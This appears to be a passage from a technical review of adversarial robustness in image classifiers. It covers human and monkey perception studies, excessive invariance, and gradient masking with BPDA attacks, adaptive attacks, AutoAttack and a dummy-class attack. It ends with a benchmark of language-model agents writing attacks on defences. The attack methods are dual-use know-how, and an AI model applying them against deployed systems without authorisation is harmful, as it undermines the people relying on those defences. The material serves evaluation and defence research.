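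Human error is also hard to define. The first premise of the argument for stability is that a change too small to see leaves the true category unchanged, and for photographs the true category is usually whatever people say it is. By that definition, people could never be wrong. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, therefore treated the label people had given the original picture as correct. They used changes small enough that a viewer with unlimited time would generally still give that label, so a viewer in a hurry could be wrong by giving a different one.

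### Pictures shown for a fraction of a second

Elsayed and colleagues designed their perturbations against ten ImageNet networks at once, each with an extra first layer that imitates the blurring in the human eye. Thirty-eight people pressed a button to choose between two labels: cat or dog, spider or snake, or broccoli or cabbage. Each picture appeared for about 63 milliseconds, followed by a rapid series of random high-contrast patterns. The perturbations could change each pixel value by up to 32/255, which is four times the usual limit for CIFAR-10 and large enough to notice.

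Any visible noise could make a picture harder to recognise at that speed, so the researchers used two controls. In one, they turned the perturbation upside down, which keeps its size and texture but breaks its alignment with the picture. The flipped perturbation changed the answers of two test networks on fewer than 1.5% of images. In the other, they took a picture of neither a cat nor a dog, such as an aeroplane, altered it so that networks would call it a dog, and offered only "cat" and "dog" as answers. People chose the answer the change was meant to produce more than half the time, and the same happened with the other two pairs of labels.

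People were also less accurate with the aligned perturbation than with the upside-down one. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment with the same design and number of participants, in which error rates differed by 4 to 9 percentage points (95% confidence interval).

Part of this difference may arise simply because an aligned perturbation can hide the details that distinguish a cat from a dog, while the upside-down version may miss them. When Veerabadran and colleagues gave 50 people unlimited time for the cat and dog task, the error rate was still 13.5% with the aligned perturbation, compared with 8.9% for the control. The aeroplane result is harder to explain this way, because hiding parts of an aeroplane gives people no reason to prefer "dog" to "cat".

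Elsayed and colleagues report that the perturbations generally didn't fool people who could look for as long as they liked. They suggest that the visual cortex's many feedback connections, which their networks lacked, may correct a mistaken first impression if they have time to act. Alternatively, they suggest, people with unlimited time may be just as vulnerable, but to perturbations that an attacker can't find using networks without feedback. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

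### Forced choices with unlimited time

Veerabadran and colleagues also ran experiments with much smaller budgets, from 2/255 to 16/255, and no time limit. Participants saw two altered versions of the same photograph and chose the one that looked more like a given class, such as a cat. Three experiments, each with almost 400 people, compared different versions:

- One version was more typical of its own class, according to the networks, and the other less typical.
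- One version had a perturbation towards a wrong class, and the other had the mirror image of that perturbation.
- The two versions had perturbations towards two different wrong classes.

In all three experiments, people tended to choose the same version as the networks. The average preference was a few percentage points above an even split. The comparison between two wrong classes is the most convincing, because people chose differently between the same two pictures depending on which class they were asked about. Sharpening, blurring or visible noise could not easily explain that. However, participants had to answer some odd questions, such as which of two omelettes looked more like a cat.

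At the smallest budget, people's choices matched the perturbation on 52% of trials. For a network that the researchers had not used to build the perturbations, the figure was 85.3%. Suppose that a viewer follows the perturbation on a share q of trials and guesses on the rest. The expected share of matching choices is then

q + (1 − q)/2

which gives q = 4% for people and about 71% for the network.

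The shift to 52% is small but statistically reliable. It shows that human vision responds to something in the perturbations, in the direction that the networks predict. It doesn't show that people mistake an omelette for a cat, because the two versions are almost identical and a tiny difference can decide the choice. In ordinary classification, the original object outweighs the perturbation, and people made relatively few errors when classifying single altered pictures, even at 16/255. In network terms, the perturbation shifts the scores slightly but leaves the winning label well ahead. The small shift also doesn't show that people are robust, since a perturbation designed for human vision might have a much larger effect.

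Forced-choice tests can also exaggerate how much people and networks agree. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, found that people could anticipate the labels that networks gave to many kinds of deceptive image, including collages and patterns like television static. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, found that this agreement was weak and varied greatly from person to person and from image to image. Participants had only a few labels to choose from, so they could often make an educated guess from a superficial feature such as colour. When the researchers controlled for the choice of images and labels, agreement fell almost to chance.

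### Perturbations from adversarially trained networks

Perturbations affect people much more strongly if they are made with an adversarially trained network than with an ordinary one. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) used PGD to alter photographs of nine kinds of animal, using an ordinary ResNet50 and versions adversarially trained with different L2 budgets. The 119 participants, recruited online, saw each picture for 200 milliseconds and then chose one of nine labels.

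At an L2 budget of 30, perturbations built on the ordinary network had little effect on people. When the perturbations were built on a network adversarially trained at a budget of 3, about 90% of people's answers no longer matched the original animal. When the researchers chose a target animal in advance, people gave that label about 60% of the time, compared with 11% for random guessing. Blending in a photograph of the target animal within the same budget had no such effect. Viewing times from 100 to 800 milliseconds made little difference, so the result doesn't seem to depend on haste.

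People were still more robust than the networks. Perturbations typically had to be about twice as large to change people's answers as often as those of a separately trained copy of the robust network.

An L2 budget of 30 is small only by some standards. Gaziv and colleagues chose it because people can still recognise pictures with random noise of that norm, and two ImageNet photographs are typically about 130 apart. But a perturbation of norm 30 spread evenly over a 224 by 224 colour image changes each value by about 20 of the 255 brightness steps. Adding a white line, one pixel wide, across a black picture of that size is also within the budget, since the change has an L2 norm of √(224 × 3), or about 26.

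Dai and Gifford use line drawings to show that a small change to an image can alter what people see in it. Adding the outline of a parachute to a photograph changes very few pixels, yet a viewer immediately sees a parachute. They conclude that some small changes should also alter the output of a computer system that matched human vision.

The animal experiment therefore refutes the assumption that any change with a small enough norm leaves an image's category unchanged. That assumption is a common substitute for the first premise, but the experiment doesn't refute the premise itself, which concerns changes that people can't see. The experiment also shows that tests with random noise can mislead about people as well as networks, since people withstood random noise of length 30 but not a chosen perturbation of the same length. It is less clear whether their new answers were errors. If an altered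 picture of a dog now has the visible features of a cat, "cat" may be a reasonable answer.

### Neurons in monkey visual cortex

Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust*, looked for adversarial perturbations of individual recording sites in a monkey's brain. They recorded from 21 sites in the inferior temporal cortex, the last stage of the visual pathway that primates use to recognise objects. Since they couldn't compute the gradient of a neuron's response, they built a model of the sites and improved it over six days:

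1. They started from an adversarially trained network with one output for each site.
2. For each site, they ran PGD on the model to find the perturbations that should change the site's response most.
3. They showed the monkey the original and altered pictures for 100 milliseconds each and recorded the responses.
4. They retrained the model on these recordings and used it to build the next day's perturbations.

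Between the second and sixth days, the effect of perturbations with an L2 norm of 1 grew by a factor of 2.7. An early attack would therefore have made the neurons look much more robust than they were, and even the final measurements are only lower bounds on their sensitivity.

To compare neurons with network units, the researchers divided the change in response by how much the response normally varied across unaltered pictures. By this measure, the neural sites were about a tenth as sensitive as units near the output of an ordinary ResNet50. But they were slightly more sensitive than units in two adversarially trained networks, even though the researchers had full access to the networks' weights and only an approximate model of the neurons.

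Many recording sites respond more strongly to some categories than to others. Perturbations with an average L2 norm of about 4 could make a site respond to a picture from its least preferred category as strongly as it normally did to one from its most preferred category. At an average norm of 10, the average response was 310 spikes per second, compared with 216 for the preferred category.

Guo and colleagues also measured whether people could see the perturbations. They showed 50 people two pictures in quick succession and asked whether the pictures were identical. When the difference had an L2 norm of 1, people were right 51% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In this test, people could barely detect perturbations that changed the activity of neurons in the monkey.

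The researchers measured neural responses, not the monkey's judgements about the pictures, so their results don't show that it misperceived anything. Each perturbation also targeted a single site, whereas recognition draws on many. Guo and colleagues suggest that other neurons may correct the error, or that primates may be less robust to such attacks than they appear.

### When the right answer changes

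A network can also fail by giving the same answer when the true category has changed. This is called excessive invariance. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, took the idea from Jacobsen and colleagues' work of 2019. They define an invariance adversarial example as an altered image x′ within the budget for which

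f(x′) = f(x) but O(x′) ≠ O(x)

where O(x) is the label that people give to x.

In one example, changing 20 of the 784 pixels in a handwritten 3 turns it into a 5. If a network labels the original correctly and keeps the same label whenever up to 20 pixels change, it will wrongly call the altered digit a 3. Better training can't solve this problem, because the 20-pixel limit allows changes that turn one digit into another.

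The L-infinity norm has the same problem. If 0 is blank paper and 1 is full ink, a budget of 0.5 is enough to turn every pixel mid-grey. All digits can then become the same grey image, so no classifier could be right about all of them. At 0.4, ink can fade to 0.6 and blank paper can darken to 0.4, which is enough to redraw many digits.

Tramèr and colleagues wrote a program that looks for the closest training image of a different digit, allowing for small shifts and rotations, and uses the difference to alter the original. They made 100 altered digits for each norm and asked 40 people to label samples of them. They counted a label as changed if at least 70% of people agreed on the same new digit. They then tested networks on the pictures whose most common human label had changed:

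| Allowed change | Digits with a changed label | Ordinary network agreed with people | Adversarially trained network agreed with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 25 pixels, by any amount | 55% | 80% | 56% |
| Every pixel, by up to 0.3 | 21% | 33% | 0% |
| Every pixel, by up to 0.4 | 37% | 51% | 16% |

The adversarially trained network had learned to resist L-infinity perturbations of up to 0.3. The 0% agreement with people comes from a small number of pictures, but the robust networks did worse than the ordinary one in every comparison. Agreement also fell as the researchers raised the perturbation limit in training, and even limits below 0.1 made networks more vulnerable to this failure.

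A certificate does not protect against excessive invariance. Tramèr and colleagues tested a 2019 network with a proof that at least 87% of MNIST test images would keep their correct labels under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel. On the 100 digits altered within that limit, the network gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people only 63% of the time. On 50 digits that one of the researchers edited by hand, it agreed with people only 12% of the time. The proof is correct, but it guarantees only that the network's answer stays the same, and for these pictures the right answer has changed.

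Excessively invariant networks can still do well on MNIST's ordinary test images because the dataset contains only neat, centred digits. An altered digit like the 5 may never appear among them, so misclassifying it wouldn't lower a network's score. Tramèr and colleagues suggest that the networks rely on patterns that are too stable, the reverse of non-robust features. For example, the number of bright pixels is a fairly good sign of an 8 in MNIST and survives large perturbations, but it isn't what makes a digit an 8. Randomly rotating and shifting the training digits reduced the problem, although networks trained to resist large perturbations still did worse than an ordinary one.

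#### Distance and perceived similarity

In principle, a better measure of distance would remove the conflict. It would have to place every picture with the same label as x closer to x than any picture with a different label. Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding such a measure is as hard as solving the classification task, because anyone who had one could always label a new picture correctly by copying the label of the nearest labelled example.

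Norms also match perception poorly in photographs. In one ImageNet picture, replacing a goldfinch with a pineapple requires a change with an L2 norm of 19, while random noise with the same norm is imperceptible. Guo and colleagues use this comparison to criticise the 2018 experiment with briefly shown pictures, because its budget of 32/255 corresponds to an L2 norm of 48.7. Changes that large can replace an object, so the budget alone doesn't guarantee that the category is unchanged. Elsayed and colleagues relied instead on people viewing the pictures without a time limit.

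### The highest score a benchmark can ask for

The usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255 is smaller, but it already allows some invalid images. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* estimated how many by testing people on attacks against a network from 2024. Its developers trained it adversarially on 300 million synthetic images, and it reached 74% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, beating the previous record by about three points.

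The researchers then showed people attacked images that had fooled the network. From this small study, they estimated that people would label about 90% of the attacked test set correctly and that the other 10% of the images had no valid label. If the network got all of those images wrong, they accounted for almost two-fifths of its apparent error rate of 26%.

If a benchmark keeps the original labels, it is therefore fair to expect a score of at most about 90% on these images. The 2024 network was 26 points below a perfect score but only 16 points below this limit.

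The same researchers also estimated how robust accuracy improves with network size and with the amount and quality of training data. Their formula predicts that accuracy will level off near 90% even with unlimited computation. Reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of the time. Human performance was also estimated at about 90%, but that figure comes from a small study, and the formula extrapolates far beyond any network the researchers trained, so the match could be partly a coincidence.

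The highest fair score may also differ between networks. The invalid images came from attacks on a robust network, and the experiment by Gaziv and colleagues suggests that attacks on an ordinary network would change people's answers much less often. As networks become more robust, attacks may have to rely more on changes that people also see, which would make a larger share of the attacked images invalid.

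The 90% figure does not measure human robustness either, because people saw only images that were designed to fool the network using full access to its weights. Human vision therefore does not yet refute the claim that vulnerability is inevitable. People clearly withstand perturbations that defeat ordinary networks, but nobody knows how small a perturbation designed to fool a person could be.

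## When a failed attack is mistaken for robustness

An evaluator who has a network's weights can attack it directly, but a failed attack has two possible explanations. Either the network has no adversarial example within the perturbation budget, or it has one that the attack missed. The measured robust accuracy is the same in both cases.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, point out that an attacker can refute a claim of robustness with one method that works, while a defender has to show that no method works, including methods nobody has thought of yet.

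Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, compare the defender's claim to a theorem and the evaluation to its proof. A mathematician can reject a proof because it contains an error, without showing that the theorem is false. They argue that readers should likewise assume a defence doesn't work until its evaluation is sound. In practice, critics have had to produce adversarial examples before anyone would call a defence broken. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAdvExBench*, count more than thirty peer-reviewed defences that later analysis has shown to be ineffective.

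### How a gradient can mislead an attack

Most attacks, including PGD, follow the gradient of the loss. A model has gradient masking when its gradients are useless to such an attack but it still has adversarial examples.

An attack can fail simply because a network's scores have been multiplied by a constant. Suppose the correct label's score is 10 higher than that of the only other label. The network then gives the wrong label a probability of about 0.00005, and the gradient of the usual loss is proportional to this probability. If someone multiplies both scores by 100, the difference becomes 1,000 and the probability falls to about 10⁻⁴³⁴, which standard computer arithmetic rounds to zero. The computed gradient is then exactly zero, so PGD has no direction to follow. But the network still gives every image the same label as before, so it has the same adversarial examples.

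Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found this problem in a published CIFAR-10 network. Almost every entry in its gradients was zero, and PGD had little effect. When Croce and Hein divided the network's output scores by a constant, the same attack found many more errors.

Athalye and colleagues distinguish three forms of masking that result from the design of a defence:

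- Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, because the defence contains a step with no useful derivative, such as rounding, or a numerically unstable calculation.
- Stochastic gradients come from defences that make random choices each time they process an image. A gradient computed for one set of choices may be wrong for the next.
- Vanishing or exploding gradients come from very long calculations, for example when a defence runs a second network many times to clean up the image. The gradient is a product of many derivatives, so it can shrink almost to zero or become enormous.

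They call these obfuscated gradients. A network can also learn to mask its gradients during training, even if nothing in its design requires it.

### Attacking through a rounding step

Many defences process the image x before the classifier f receives it. They may compress it as a JPEG or reduce the number of brightness levels to try to erase the perturbation. If g is this preprocessing step, the defended classifier computes f(g(x)).

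Suppose that g rounds each of two pixels to the nearest multiple of 0.2, and that the classifier then computes

s = g(x₁) − g(x₂) − 0.1

and answers A if s is positive and B if it is negative. The image is (0.65, 0.45), its correct label is A, and the budget is 0.10. A tiny change to either pixel leaves the rounded values at (0.6, 0.4), so the derivative of s with respect to each pixel is zero. Ordinary PGD stays where it is, and the image looks robust.

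Athalye and colleagues get around this with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attack rounds the pixels as usual when it computes the score, but calculates the gradient as if the rounding function g returned its input unchanged. This is reasonable because g(x) is close to x. The graph of g is a staircase with zero slope on every step, but overall it rises at the same rate as a straight line.

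Without the rounding, the derivatives of s would be 1 and −1. To lower s, the attack therefore decreases the first pixel and increases the second. With a step size of 0.03, it succeeds in two steps:

| | Image | After rounding | s | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (0.65, 0.45) | (0.6, 0.4) | 0.1 | A |
| Step 1 | (0.62, 0.48) | (0.6, 0.4) | 0.1 | A |
| Step 2 | (0.59, 0.51) | (0.6, 0.6) | −0.1 | B |

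The first step doesn't change the score, but the second raises x₂ above 0.5, so it rounds up. Neither pixel has changed by more than 0.06.

If a step changes the image's format, the attacker can't treat it as an identity function, but can replace it with any smooth function that resembles it. The substitute should be used only to calculate the gradient. When Athalye and colleagues also used a substitute to compute the scores, the attack failed completely against one defence and was many times weaker against another. BPDA usually needs more steps than an ordinary attack because each gradient is slightly wrong.

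The other two forms need different corrections. For a random defence, the attacker averages the gradient over many random draws. If the defence uses a long clean-up calculation g, the attacker can restrict the search to images that g leaves unchanged. If x = h(z) always produces such an image, then g(h(z)) = h(z), and the attacker can take the gradient of f(h(z)) with respect to z without going through g.

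### Nine defences from 2018

Athalye and colleagues used these methods on defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. They attacked all nine that claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof, each under the threat model its developers had specified. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and the attacks defeated six of those completely and the other partly.

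| Defence | Form of masking | Images | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Shattered | CIFAR-10 | 0% |
| Input transformations | Shattered, partly random | ImageNet | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | Shattered | CIFAR-10 | 5% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | Random | CIFAR-10 | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | Random | ImageNet | 0% |
| PixelDefend | Vanishing or exploding | CIFAR-10 | 9% |
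| Defense-GAN | Vanishing or exploding | MNIST | 55% |
| Adversarial training | None found | CIFAR-10 | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | None found | CIFAR-10 | 15% |

The budgets differ, so the rows can't be used to rank the defences. For example, the 15% for cascade adversarial training was measured with half the budget used for the 47%.

Thermometer encoding replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Its developers wanted to break up the near-linear behaviour that Goodfellow and colleagues had blamed for adversarial examples. They reported 50% robust accuracy for the encoding alone and 80% for the encoding combined with adversarial training. The BPDA attack reduced these figures to 0% and 30%. Adversarial training alone gave about 50% in the same comparison, so adding the encoding had made the network less robust, probably because the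 developers had generated the training examples with a weak attack, which left the network vulnerable to a stronger one.

The developers of random resizing and padding had considered a stronger attack that covered more of the possible random choices, but dismissed it as "computationally impossible". The strongest attack they tried left the network with 32.8% accuracy. Athalye and colleagues reduced this to 0% by averaging gradients, even when they counted an attack as successful only if the network was wrong in all ten trials.

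Defense-GAN, which partly failed, replaces each image with the closest one that a separate generator network can produce. But the generator can produce adversarial examples, and a perfect version of the defence would pass these on unchanged. The real program finds the closest image only approximately, which disrupted the attack based on these examples. A second attack, using BPDA, succeeded 45% of the time. The remaining protection seems to have come from the program's inaccuracy.

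Adversarial training held up much better. The 47% was close to what Mądry and colleagues had reported, and Athalye and colleagues found no sign of masking. The figure is only an upper bound, but it is more convincing than the others because many researchers have since tried to lower it. In their 2026 review of defences, Zhang and colleagues still describe adversarial training as empirically robust, although it works poorly for large models and doesn't protect against attacks outside the threat model used in training.

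### Warning signs

Athalye and colleagues listed five results that suggest gradient masking:

1. A one-step attack works better than an attack with many steps.
2. A black-box attack works better than a white-box attack.
3. An attack with no limit on the perturbation still fails on some images.
4. Random sampling finds adversarial examples where a gradient-based attack finds none.
5. A larger budget doesn't lead to more successful attacks.

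Each of these should be impossible if the attack is working properly. For example, a white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can, and an attacker with no limit on changes to the image can replace it entirely. The original thermometer encoding paper reported an example of the second sign. Its white-box attack left the adversarially trained version with 80% accuracy, but adversarial examples transferred from another network reduced accuracy to 67%.

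The list was only meant to help people notice masking, and it was published with a warning that it might not cover every case. Others still used it as a checklist and concluded that a defence with none of the signs must be robust. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) presents parametric noise injection as a counterexample. This defence adds random noise to a network's weights or internal values and learns how much to add. It had passed all five checks in its developers' evaluation.

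Popovic and colleagues adversarially trained ResNet50 networks with and without this noise on 100 ImageNet classes. Against ten steps of PGD at a budget of 4/255, the network without noise kept 50.9% accuracy and the one with noise in its weights kept 60.6%, an apparent gain of almost ten points. When the attack averaged each gradient over 25 random draws, accuracy with noise fell to 44.5%, so the noise had made the network less robust. Four other versions of the noise also showed a gain under PGD but a loss under the averaged attack, as did all three versions they tried in a transformer.

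The checklist probably misses the noise because the noise makes gradients less accurate without destroying them. PGD still makes progress, and ten steps lower accuracy more than one step, which left it at 71.2%. The attack therefore appears to work properly but is weaker than it should be. Popovic and colleagues recommend adding averaged gradients to the checklist, but acknowledge that this test might also miss some masking.

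Evaluators can also track an attack step by step, and Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, tested whether this reveals how robust a network is. He trained small networks adversarially on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, with a budget of 0.1 or 0.2. Under attacks with a budget of 0.1, the networks' average final losses were similar, at 0.388 and 0.440, but at a budget of 0.2 their robust accuracies were 8.4% and 68.2%. Durgule concludes that loss curves are a poor guide to robustness, and that the step at which the network first makes a mistake is a better one.

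The loss comparison is weaker than it looks because it mixes two budgets. At a budget of 0.1, where he recorded the losses, the networks had similar robust accuracies of 73.0% and 75.3%, so one would expect similar losses. His result on gradient directions is more useful. At the start of the attack, successive gradients had an average cosine similarity of 0.76 in the first network and 0.20 in the second, although the two were about equally robust at that budget. Consistent gradients may make an attack run smoothly, but in this experiment they didn't indicate how robust the network was.

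### Attacks designed for one defence

The failures of 2018 led developers to test their work with adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the particular defence. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report that almost no defences were tested this way in 2017, about a third were in 2018, and nearly all were by 2020. They examined thirteen recent defences from leading conferences and substantially reduced the accuracy of every one. Most were no more robust than an undefended network.

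Developers had often tested their defences with attacks adapted to earlier defences, without changing them. The successful attacks needed no new techniques. They were simpler than the ones in the original papers and concentrated on the few parts of each defence that mattered. One defence ended by computing log(exp(y)), which equals y in exact arithmetic but makes the gradients unstable on a computer. Removing that step was enough to break the defence.

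#### k-Winners-Take-All

One of the thirteen was designed to mask gradients. It replaces ReLU with k-Winners-Take-All, which keeps only the k largest outputs of each layer and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image can change which outputs are kept, making the network's scores jump. Between jumps the scores are almost flat, so the gradient describes only a tiny region and can't be used to predict the scores beyond the next jump.

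The developers reported 13.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255, and 50.0% when they added adversarial training. They ran gradient-based attacks for only 20 to 40 steps. They also tried transferring adversarial examples from separately trained copies, which they considered the strongest kind of black-box attack. Tramèr and colleagues disagree, observing that even the best transfer attacks usually succeed less than half the time and so can't refute a claim of 50% robust accuracy.

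Their own attack averaged the gradient over 20,000 random perturbations, each about as large as the budget, to find which way the loss rose over a wider area despite the small jumps. After 100 steps, accuracy was 0% for the ordinary network and 0.16% for the adversarially trained one. The defence had therefore undone almost all the benefit of adversarial training. Thermometer encoding had also reduced that benefit, but by less.

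#### The Odds are Odd

This defence tries to detect adversarial examples and reject them. It assumes that an ordinary image keeps roughly the same scores when someone adds random noise, while an adversarial one does not. Let y be the predicted label, i another label, z the scores and η the noise. The detector computes

average over η of [zᵢ(x + η) − z_y(x + η)]  +  [z_y(x) − zᵢ(x)]

The second bracket is the predicted label's lead over label i on the image itself. The first is the same lead under noise, with its sign reversed. If noise doesn't affect the lead, the two cancel. If the total exceeds a threshold for any i, the detector rejects the image.

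Standard attacks are easy to catch this way. PGD keeps raising the loss after the label has changed, which gives the wrong label an unusually large lead and makes the second bracket large. Carlini and Wagner's attack searches for the smallest perturbation, so it stops just across the boundary. The wrong label's lead is small there, but noise often pushes the image back across, which makes the first bracket large. The reported detection rate on CIFAR-10 was 71.4%.

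An attacker who knows how the detector works can avoid both extremes. Tramèr and colleagues used PGD to alter each image so that its scores would match those of an ordinary picture from another class. The classifier was wrong every time, and the detector caught 17% of the altered images with one type of noise and 10% with ten types. When they also averaged over the noise during the attack, the detector caught none, which is fewer than the number of ordinary photographs it would have rejected by mistake.

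The detector detected patterns produced by particular attacks, not a property shared by all adversarial examples. Tramèr and colleagues expected score matching to work less well on adversarially trained networks, whose scores are harder to control, but they did not settle how well the detector would work with such a network.

"On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses" concludes that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, because no single strategy would have broken all thirteen defences it examined. In 2025, researchers found that most of twelve published defences for language models also failed under adaptive testing.

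### Planting an example that the attack should find

If an evaluator can't tell whether an attack is good enough, one solution is to try it on a case where the answer is known. Chemists do this with a positive control, a sample that definitely contains the substance they are testing for. If the test comes out negative, the test is at fault. Zimmermann and colleagues built the equivalent for adversarial attacks. For each test image, they modify the defended network so that an adversarial example must exist:

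1. They generate random points well inside the budget around the image, and at least one point exactly at its edge.
2. They run all these points through every layer of the network except the last.
3. They replace the last layer with a new one, trained to answer "inside" or "edge".
4. They check that the new layer classifies all these points correctly, and skip the image if it doesn't.
5. They run the original attack on the modified network, starting from the unaltered image.

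The unaltered image counts as "inside", so each edge point is an adversarial example within the perturbation budget. An attack that finds no adversarial example in this test is too weak to show that the original network has none. The test leaves most of the defended network unchanged, so anything in the unchanged layers that masks gradients will still hinder the attack.

The planted examples must also be hard enough to find. To check this, Zimmermann and colleagues give a random search about as many attempts as the attack gets. If the random search does almost as well, the test is too easy to be informative.

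They applied the test to the original evaluations of thirteen published defences and required an attack to succeed on at least 95% of images. Eleven evaluations failed. Other researchers had already broken nine of those eleven defences, but no one had yet broken the other two.

Against one defence, the original attack found the planted example only 4% of the time. The researchers found in the code that the network's batch normalisation was still updating its statistics during the attack, so the network kept changing. They fixed this and increased the PGD steps from 20 to 75. The attack then found a planted example every time, and the defence's robust accuracy fell from 60.15% to at most 1%.

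The second defence used a detector, which its developers did not account for in their attack. There are two tests for attacks on such defences. In one, the attack must find a planted example that the detector accepts, and in the other, one that the detector rejects. An attack that doesn't account for the detector is unlikely to pass both. The developers' attack scored 26% and 63% on the two tests. An attack that accounted for the detector scored 99% and reduced the defence's robust accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

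Two flawed evaluations passed the test. In the first, the attack worked, but its users had given it the network's predicted labels instead of the correct ones. On images the network already got wrong, the attack therefore sometimes corrected the mistake. The test couldn't expose this bug because the modified network always classifies the unaltered image correctly. In the second, random search found more than 75% of the planted examples, and the researchers could not make the test harder.

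Failing the test is not conclusive either. Against four defences, even the later attacks that broke them scored below 95%. These attacks may have been good enough to refute the robustness claims without being the best possible.

### A standard set of attacks and its blind spot

Designing a new attack for each defence takes time and skill, and results from different attacks are hard to compare. Croce and Hein created AutoAttack, a fixed procedure with no settings to adjust. It combines four attacks, and an image counts as robust only if all four fail on it.

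The first is a version of PGD that adjusts its step size automatically. It starts with a step size of twice the budget and checks its progress at set intervals. If fewer than three-quarters of the recent steps have raised the loss, or if the best result has stopped improving, it halves the step size and continues from the best point so far.

The second uses the same procedure with a different loss. If z_y is the correct label's score, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest scores, the basic form of this loss is

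−(z_y − the highest score among the other labels) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)

Multiplying all scores by 100 scales the top and bottom of the fraction by the same factor, so the loss stays the same. This prevents the masking that large scores cause. AutoAttack uses a variant that targets nine wrong labels in turn.

The third attack, FAB, searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. The fourth, Square Attack, is a black-box random search with up to 5,000 queries. It doesn't need gradients, so masking them doesn't directly affect it.

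Different attacks can give very different results for the same network. For one defence in Zimmermann and colleagues' study, accuracy was 32.3% under the original PGD attack, 8.2% under the self-adjusting version and 0.7% under FAB.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 networks from 35 papers. In all but two cases, they measured a lower robust accuracy than the paper had reported, and for 13 networks the difference was more than ten points. They presented AutoAttack as the minimum test for any new defence, not as the ultimate attack, but many researchers have since treated it as the standard measurement.

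All four attacks assume that any label other than the correct one counts as success. Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)*, show that this assumption fails for a recent type of defence. In these defences, a network for K classes has 2K outputs, with a "dummy" partner for each real class. The network learns to label an ordinary cat "cat" and an adversarially altered cat "dummy cat". A final step converts "dummy cat" back to "cat".

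Suppose an attack changes the scores to 2 for "cat", 5 for "dummy cat" and 4 for "dog". "Cat" no longer has the highest score, so the attack has met its goal. But the final answer is still "cat". To cause a real error, the attacker has to push some other class above both:

max(z_cat, z_dummy cat) < the highest score among all other outputs

AutoAttack is not designed to lower the "cat" and "dummy cat" scores together. Lowering the "cat" score naturally raises the "dummy cat" score, because the network is trained to classify altered cat images as "dummy cat". Yu and colleagues' attack lowers both scores, giving more weight to whichever is currently higher.

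At a budget of 8/255, the results for three defences of this kind were:

| Training method combined with dummy classes | CIFAR-10, AutoAttack | CIFAR-10, new attack | CIFAR-100, AutoAttack | CIFAR-100, new attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD adversarial training | 58.61% | 29.52% | 25.20% | 10.55% |
| MART | 50.18% | 39.83% | 27.44% | 17.33% |
| Consistency training | 57.18% | 31.32% | 25.66% | 14.21% |

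CIFAR-100 is a similar collection with 100 classes. AutoAttack used 4,900 steps and the new attack 1,000, so extra computation doesn't explain the difference. Against the first defence on CIFAR-10, a 100-step version of the new attack overtook AutoAttack's final result after three steps.

Yu and colleagues describe these defences as exploiting the standard evaluation. This may be unintentional, because developers who keep the ideas that score well on a well-known test can end up with a defence fitted to it. Either way, AutoAttack may greatly overestimate the robustness of an unusual defence. The new attack is designed for dummy classes, so it may also overestimate the robustness of the next defence that works differently.

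### Attacks written by AI agents

If adaptive attacks need a person to study each defence, a program that could do the studying would make thorough testing much easier. AutoAdvExBench, from March 2025, measures how well language-model agents can do this. Carlini and colleagues started with more than 600,000 papers, narrowed them down to 211 distinct image defences with published code, and got the code from 46 papers to run, which gave them 51 implementations. They added 24 simplified defences from a self-study course, which have clean code and are easy to analyse.

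An agent receives the code, a budget and 1,000 images, and must return altered versions of the images. Carlini and colleagues count a defence as broken if its accuracy on the altered images is less than half its accuracy on the originals. They gave the agents four tasks in order: run the defended network, make it differentiable, carry out a one-step attack, and extend that attack to projected gradient descent (PGD).

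Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best on the real defences, breaking 11 of 51 (21%). It got 31 to run in the required form, made 22 differentiable and completed the one-step attack on 13. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best on the exercises, breaking 18 of 24 (75%) compared with 13 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but it was much less successful on the real defences. Success on the exercises therefore didn't predict success on real defences.

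Gradient masking was one of the main obstacles. After getting a defence to run, the agent usually failed to make it differentiable because it couldn't find a smooth substitute for some step. In one case, it wrote a substitute gradient that returned the sum of the pixels, which was nonzero but gave no useful direction. When the PGD attack followed a misleading gradient, the agent never worked out how to correct it. Other failures had nothing to do with robustness. No model broke any of the 16 defences written in an old version of TensorFlow, a programming library, mostly because the models kept calling functions that version didn't have.

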